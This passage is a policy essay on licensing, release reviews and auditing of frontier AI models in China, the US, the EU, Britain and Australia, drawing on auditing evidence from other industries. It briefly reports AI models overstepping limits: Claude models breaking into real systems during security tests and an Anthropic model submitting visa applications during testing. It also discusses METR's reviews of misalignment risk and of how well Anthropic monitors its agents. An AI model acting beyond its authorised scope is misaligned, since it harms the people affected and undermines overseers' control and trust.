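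The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability and impose fines. No fine is publicly known after four months, which is unsurprising because the Commission must first set out its findings and hear the developer's reply. Requests for information can stay confidential, so outsiders may not learn of the first uses of these powers for some time. The Commission can act before or after a release, but a developer that has submitted its report does not have to wait for an answer before launching the model.

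## Release by government permission in China and the United States

In China, the provider of a public chatbot cannot release it until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, accepts its filing. Developers of general-purpose models in Europe do not have to wait for such approval. American law does not require it either, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the government's request until officials cleared it.

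### China's filing procedure

In March 2022 China introduced a register for recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what appears in a news or video feed, and gave companies ten working days after launch to file. Article 17 of the 2023 rules on generative AI appears to change little, since it refers back to that register and adds a security assessment, but in practice officials created a second, much harder procedure for chatbots and image generators. *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics*, a 2024 article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructs this procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers. Companies usually complete the older algorithm filing first, which is largely a formality.

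The Guangzhou government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the harder procedure. Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer a homework chatbot. It gets the filing form from the provincial office of the CAC and carries out the security assessment using question banks and data samples. It then submits the assessment report with its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.

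The company must also give officials two kinds of test account, one with its extra moderation filters and one without. Testers can compare them to tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter. The special access OpenAI gave AISI let it make the same distinction.

The provincial office reads the documents and tests the service. If it finds problems, it tells the company what to fix, and the company revises its paperwork or adjusts the model and tries again. Once the provincial office approves, the national CAC reviews the documents again and does its own technical evaluation. A company that fails here must file again. If it passes, it receives a filing number, which it must display in the app or on the product page, and the CAC adds the service to a public register.

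Companies that build on someone else's filed model can register with the provincial office without submitting a security assessment report.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 applications had completed the lighter registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest register notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC accepted 497 filings in those ten months, more than the 446 it accepted in all of 2025.

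Beijing officials said in February that the average filing took two months and credited one-to-one guidance for companies, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had 216 filed models, more than anywhere else in China, so offices with less practice may well be slower.

### What China refuses

Nobody outside the government can calculate a refusal rate, because the CAC publishes only the filings it accepts. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always change its model and try again, though some companies may keep doing this for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45% had completed a filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have wanted to launch a public service.

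Scholars have disagreed about whether to call this system registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who said that many companies only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described something closer to licensing, because regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The evidence favours Sheehan's description, since officials test a service before the public can use it and can keep it offline until they are satisfied with its answers.

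Companies that skip the procedure risk losing their distribution. In July 2023, shortly before the generative AI rules took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services and told their makers that they lacked a permit required under earlier rules, according to the lawyers Xie and Zhao (解 and 赵, 2023) in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. Enforcement has since grown. The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that the first phase of a national campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, though this figure doesn't show how many had failed to file.

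### Content and catastrophe

Everyone interviewed for Bit Wise expected officials to concentrate on content. The 31 risk categories in the national standard also suggest this focus, since they omit malware and biological weapons.

The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes keeping sensitive material out of training data. It also discusses loss of human control, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In February 2026 CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, as the newsletter AI Safety in China reported. But the published filing requirements don't include these tests, and CAICT belongs to a different part of the government from the CAC.

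*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that China could extend its existing assessments to more severe threats. The trade publication Compliance Week expects Beijing to do this when a Chinese model causes the kind of alarm that Anthropic's Mythos caused in Washington. Finding people to run the tests would be harder. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that in both countries the bodies with authority over AI lack the specialist capacity to evaluate frontier models, while the bodies that have the expertise are often not in charge. China's filing rules also leave out models that a company uses only internally.

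### The American order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. Once the NSA has used its classified benchmark to designate a model as "covered", the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order aims to give these partners time to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers have it. It also tells officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

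An earlier draft reportedly set a window of 90 days. The signed order's 30-day window ends when the trusted partners get the model. The order does not specify how long they may have it before the public does, so the whole delay could exceed 30 days.

Section 3(c) is the administration's main response to claims that this is licensing. According to the text the White House published, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a promise never to require permission, because it covers only how officials interpret that section and doesn't affect any powers they have under other laws, such as export controls. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not win a lawsuit just by citing Section 3(c).

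The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials showed it to more than ten companies. Gao (高, 2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported that people at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it was unclear whether the text was final. Five Democratic senators had already written to ask what standards the government was using.

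In October, when the framework was still secret, Conner listed open questions about it, including whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AISI could lose its early access to American models.

### The release of GPT-5.6

The government had influenced a major launch before the framework existed. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited release after seeing the company's plans and the models' capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

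Accounts differ on how closely officials controlled the preview. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation. Gao reports that officials approved the partners one by one, which would have given the government much more power over who could use the model. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The public had waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI intended.

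The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees this as the start of de facto licensing. Its article, also by Conner, concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It argues that the steps add up: the government punished one company, a competitor then accepted a "request", and officials announced when the competitor could proceed. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House was running a "soft compliance system", in which a company can't realistically refuse once officials decide its model threatens national security.

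The administration says the programme is voluntary, and legally it is. No licensing rule barred OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's two best models offline, so its consent is weak evidence that developers are free to refuse. GPT-5.6 is also only one case, and it came before the framework was finished. The administration's view would have much better support if a developer launched over officials' objections and suffered no retaliation.

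The American arrangement is less predictable than the Chinese one because it is informal. A company in Guangzhou knows which office to approach, which documents to send and what pass rate to aim for, while an American developer that was not at the August meeting knows none of this. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened.

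### The Clayton task force

In August the national cyber director and the Treasury and commerce secretaries were sharing the work of the reviews, with no single department or official in charge. In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which would consult AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

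The task force's first directive told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the directive followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The directive covers incidents and gives officials no say over when a model may be released.

At a meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026). The period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches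 and other problems. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, so the task force might make release reviews more formal or leave them as they are.

### Proposals for a statutory licence

Congress could replace these arrangements with a law. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under their bill, the Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in the testing and hand over information on request, including the model's code and weights. Anyone who released a covered model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

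Under the bill, which has not become law, a developer would have to submit to the tests before release, but the model would not have to pass them, so the bill falls slightly short of a licensing requirement. The Energy Department would also have to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and that system could include licences.

Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, has compared the review of AI models to drug approval. Drug approval is much stricter than the order Trump signed, which doesn't require developers to prove anything before a release.

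AI companies disagree about how far Congress should go. According to Gao, Anthropic wants mandatory testing and would let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI wants a single federal standard that replaces state laws. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which favour open-weight models, oppose early restrictions on the models themselves.

Britain has so far decided against making independent testing compulsory. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said in December 2026 that a British law would do little to slow developers because they build frontier models mainly in the United States and China. He said it might also lead them to withhold models that Britain needs for its own defence, Business Quarter reports. Reynolds prefers an international agreement, and the government plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The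 prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the option of acting before those talks finish.

Reynolds's argument is strongest against a test that only Britain requires. It is weaker against a law requiring developers to do what several already do with AISI, since those companies have kept selling in Britain. Such a law would matter mainly when a developer refused to cooperate. Funding is another obstacle. Metreweli, the intelligence chief who called for independent testing, compared AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion. AISI would probably need a much larger budget if it had to test every frontier model.

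Australia is moving the other way with the mandatory safeguards Albanese announced in November. These will create a licensing system if developers have to wait for a favourable result from the independent checks, or a compulsory audit if the checks only have to take place. Like Britain, Australia depends on models from abroad, so its experience would be a useful test of Reynolds's warning.

### Whether the delay is worth it

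The cost of waiting is the most common objection to licensing. A simple condition shows what the argument depends on. A review is worth its delay if

probability of harm × chance that review prevents it × size of harm > daily cost of delay × days

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a review has a 50% chance of preventing it. The review then prevents $500 million of damage on average. If each day of delay costs $10 million, a 30-day review costs $300 million and is worth doing. These numbers are illustrative, and modest changes to them reverse the result.

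| Chance that review prevents the harm | Length of delay | Average damage avoided | Cost of delay | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 days | $500 million | $300 million | Yes |
| 20% | 30 days | $200 million | $300 million | No |
| 50% | 90 days | $500 million | $900 million | No |
| 20% | 12 days | $200 million | $120 million | Yes |

With a 30-day delay, the review has to prevent the harm at least 30% of the time to break even. This is demanding because testers must find the danger and someone must then act on it. If testers find it 60% of the time and the developer or the government acts in half of those cases, the review only breaks even. A statutory power to refuse release would help the government act on what testers find, but it would not improve detection, which depends on skilled staff and good access.

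The 1% figure is probably too high for most models. If developers released 20 models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, there would be an 18% chance of at least one such disaster each year. At a risk of 0.1%, even a review that worked half the time would justify only five days' delay. This is a good reason to review few models and choose them carefully. It also means that catastrophic risk can't justify two months of checks on a typical Chinese homework chatbot, although the CAC's main concern is content.

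When a government review delays a model's release, the developer loses less than a full day's income for each day of delay if customers buy later, but it may lose more if a competitor launches first. Users lose whatever the model would have done for them during the delay. A review can help even if it blocks nothing, because hospitals and banks can use the model to repair their software before most attackers have it. This benefit is smaller if a similar open-weight model is about to be released.

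Opponents of licensing often point to drug approval. In 1992, drug companies began paying fees that let the US regulator hire more reviewers and work faster. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2005) estimated that the quicker access to new drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs that the regulator approved in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. Slow approval therefore does harm that is easy to overlook, because nobody can name the patients whom earlier approval would have saved.

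The same study also supports well-funded review. Reviewers became faster mainly because they had more money and staff, and companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. But hurrying a review can be dangerous. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved just before an official deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the regulator disputed the data. A slow review can also prevent a disaster. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, an American drug examiner, kept asking for more evidence on thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, very few of them in the United States.

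A 30-day wait is short compared with a standard American drug review, which takes about ten months after years of trials. But a drug may sell for decades, while a frontier model can lose its lead within months. For a model that stays ahead for six months, a 30-day wait takes up a sixth of its most valuable period.

### Whether licensing favours incumbents

A large company can bear the costs of a licence more easily than a small one. Paying ten people to prepare an application hardly matters to OpenAI but could use up much of a start-up's budget. Large companies may also help write the rules. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the Chinese safety standard that TC260 administers. For the same reason, critics were suspicious of OpenAI's support for licences in 2023.

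The usual reply is that a licence requirement can be limited to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train. This is a good answer for now, but distillation and cheaper training could bring small developers above the threshold. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which are among the largest companies in the world, oppose early restrictions, so AI companies' positions can't be explained simply as incumbents seeking protection.

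Evidence from China supports both sides. More than 1,200 services have completed the full procedure, so it hasn't reserved the market for a handful of companies. The lighter registration also spares small businesses much of the cost, but only if they build on a model that has already been filed. A start-up that wants to avoid the full procedure therefore has a reason to become a customer of a company like Alibaba or Baidu instead of training its own model.

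## Who does the auditing

Certificates, audits and licences all depend on whoever examines the model. The developer can examine the model itself or hire an outsider. The state can accredit private auditors and then assign or supervise them, or it can send its own staff.

| Arrangement | Expertise | Access | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer audits itself | Highest | Complete | None | Large, though staff have other work |
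| The developer hires an auditor | Depends on whom it picks | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the auditor wants repeat business | Grows with demand |
| The state accredits auditors and assigns or supervises them | Depends on the entry standard | The law can guarantee it | Strong if the developer neither picks nor pays | Small at first |
| The state audits | Hard to recruit | The law can compel it | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Limited by budget |

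Self-audit has strengths, but a company can easily miss its own mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and then found a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A much wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic did all this work itself and published the results, but it might not have found the fourth case if it hadn't been preparing material for METR.

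Anthropic also had a model, Mythos 5, review its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code for the review. A model can read far more than a human reviewer, but the report concerned the danger from Anthropic's own models, including Mythos 5, so the review would have been unreliable if Mythos 5 was untrustworthy.

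### What each kind of access allows

An auditor's conclusions can't go further than the access behind them.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests, as a customer would | What the product does under ordinary conditions |
| Internal versions | Test the model without refusals, and each safeguard separately | What the underlying model can do and which defences work |
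| Weights | Retrain the model and study its internal activity | Whether it has hidden abilities and how easily someone could remove its refusals |
| Records and staff | Read logs and internal documents, and question employees | Whether the company does what it says, including with unreleased models |

An auditor can have one kind of access without the others. CAISI had the weights of GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, but could not see how its Chinese developer had decided to release it. Auditors need records most when they are checking claims about the company. If a developer says that it monitors its own agents for sabotage, an outsider cannot check this by querying the public chatbot.

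*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including its security and its internal use of models. An audit at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company.

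The paper recommends level 1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, for frontier AI generally, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even the best audit available today cannot rule out that a determined developer deceived the auditor. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would gain work or influence from more auditing. That is a reason to examine their case carefully, though it hardly explains why they would admit that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

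Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't show whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The article doesn't explicitly mention weights or staff interviews, so a developer might dispute a demand for either.

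Deep access creates a security risk, because attackers could steal a developer's secrets from the auditor's computers. METR's *Updates* page lists two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises under a duty of confidentiality.

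### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how greater access changes an audit. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company did not intend. The reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes.

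The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders learned something from even this light review that they could not have found out themselves.

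The reviewers had only a document to read, so they could check Anthropic's reasoning but not its facts. They could not inspect the monitoring system, repeat an evaluation or ask an engineer whether the description was accurate. Small factual errors do occur. For example, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in May and found that Anthropic had miscounted an answer to a survey.

The terms then improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions but can still require some redactions.

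METR had already begun a deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and read internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Testers could not have made this estimate with access only to the public product.

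METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, agreed that catastrophic risk was low and added that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Readers cannot check most of the evidence for these findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was still able to disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on them.

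Brundage and colleagues see confidential evidence as the main reason to have auditors, since an expert can read what the public can't and report an opinion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this can work yet. A company's books can stay private because accountants broadly agree on how to count revenue. But nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra's objection is strong for this kind of risk, where two honest experts could read the same file and disagree, but weaker for simpler claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised.

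SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". Still, its record on independence is better than Gyges suggests. METR takes no fee from Anthropic for this work, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and has published findings unfavorable to the company. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR could do little more than protest if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

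### What happens when the client pays

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluters there had to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They left about half the plants under the usual system. For the other half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

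Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke. The true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, a sign that auditors had made them up. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

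The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. Smoke is also much easier to measure than an AI model's behaviour. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that ordinary auditors will distort their findings for a paying client, and that better incentives can largely stop them.

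New York City's experience concerns AI directly. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law that bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 40% of white applicants and 28% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.7. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum, so the employer can keep using the tool.

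*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits and found 18. The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine a decision. But employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, which makes the requirement for an independent auditor of little use and leaves outsiders unable to tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the rule. Enforcement did little to help. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city's agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

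An auditor's access matters as much as who pays for the audit, as the case of the French breast implant maker PIP shows. PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to some 300,000 women worldwide. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, acting as a notified body, approved PIP's quality system and visited its factory eight times between 1998 and 2010. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs of a problem. EU law now requires unannounced inspections for medical devices. The AI Act requires periodic audits of providers that use the notified body route, but it does not require any of them to be unannounced.

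The state can also delegate so much of the auditing that it no longer understands the product. In the United States, Boeing employees carried out much of the certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not understand the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A congressional committee's 2020 investigation cited a Boeing survey of employees who did certification work for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure. These employees had the expertise and access to assess the aircraft, but their careers depended on Boeing.

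Delegation is sometimes reasonable, since the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. But the regulator has to keep enough expertise to recognise which parts it should check itself. The FAA failed even with decades of expertise, which AI regulators would still have to build.

### Disclosure and audit laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to disclose how they manage risks, but not to get permission before deploying a model. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report on its risks, including how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services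 office within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

An early dispute showed how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company has written for itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were not required for that model. An auditor with access to internal records could have reported what OpenAI had tested and how its staff understood the rule, but the law doesn't require an audit.

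*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the California law as a way to generate evidence for later rules. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the claims. The report calls this a critical first step. But companies now disclose more than the state can readily verify, and the report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

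New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law and replaced its compute-spending test with the same $500 million revenue threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

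The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would make outside audits compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a broader discussion draft from June, which also covers CAISI and whistleblower protection (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill was pending in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*) and will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

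The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create two kinds of audit with different purposes. In one, a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would hire a third party every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor could see unredacted records and interview staff, but the developer could forbid notes and require the auditor to read documents on site. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

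A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period would also need an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not negotiate over the wording first. Anthropic could do that with METR's October review. The verifier's work would cover internal use as well as public releases.

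In exchange, the bill would block stricter state rules by stopping states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in these areas, a clause aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers are trying to shape the legislation, and Anthropic drafted its own variant of the FRONTIER Act, which leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes that variant as stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

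### Whether private verifiers would compete on leniency

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that private bodies can hire specialists and update their methods faster than a government department. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would buy oversight from a regulator of its choice, and competition would reward better and cheaper methods.

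It could also reward low standards. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time. Who pays also affected bond ratings. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did until 1974, when Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers and the gap disappeared.

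A verifier has a financial reason to be strict only if

chance of exposure × value of its licence > chance of losing the client × value of the client

Suppose a verifier has a client worth $20 million, and a harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing that client. A harsh report then costs the verifier $6 million on average. If exposure of a lenient report would cost the verifier a licence worth $50 million, the chance of exposure must be above 12% for honesty to be the more profitable choice. A verifier that expects exposure only after a disaster might put the chance at 1%. If the government repeated a fifth of the assessments at random, and these checks always revealed leniency, the chance would rise to 20%, enough to make honesty more profitable. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the threat of losing a licence does little without regular checks.

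The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Congress's auditors would report every year on the verifiers' independence. But developers would still choose their verifiers, and the test for revoking a licence is hard to apply after the fact. A verifier that took a generous view of a model's benefits could defend its judgement for years, whereas a second team can check a reading of a chimney's emissions by measuring them again.

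Random assignment would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, because probably fewer than ten developers would be large enough to need a verifier, and there might be only two or three verifiers. Central payment would be easier to arrange. The bill already has the Commerce Department collect fees from large developers to run a register, and Congress could fund the verifiers the same way. The department could also choose the verifier and replace it every few years.

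Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from the industry. The cooling-off period would make hiring harder in a field with so few experts. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has gone to work for the California office that receives companies' incident reports.

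## When the review takes place

Even a competent and independent auditor can review a model too late to prevent harm. Most of the rules described so far tie the review to release, when outsiders first get the model. By then the developer's staff may have used it for months, and testers will have given it dangerous tasks with its safeguards off. In 2026, models caused harm during both internal use and testing.

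A government could require a review at any of five points. At each later point, the reviewer knows more but can prevent less harm.

| Point of review | New evidence available | What a refusal can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The developer's plans, its security and results from smaller models | Any harm from the model, including its theft |
| Before internal use | Tests of the trained model and its conduct during training | Harm from agents working inside the company |
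| Before limited access | The model's record in employees' daily work | Misuse by partners or by people who steal their accounts |
| Before general release | Partners' experience and tests of the finished safeguards | Misuse by the public |
| After each major change | Records of public use | Faults that the change introduces |

### Before and during training

Before training there is no model to test, but smaller models give some idea of what to expect. OpenAI reported in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report that it had accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Some specific abilities were still hard to foresee. A reviewer at this stage could estimate roughly how capable a planned model will be, but not whether it will have a particular ability, such as hacking into a bank.

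Before training begins, the reviewer can judge whether the developer is ready for a dangerous model, for example whether it can protect the weights from theft and isolate its test machines. A refusal at this stage also costs the developer least, because the developer has not yet paid for the training.

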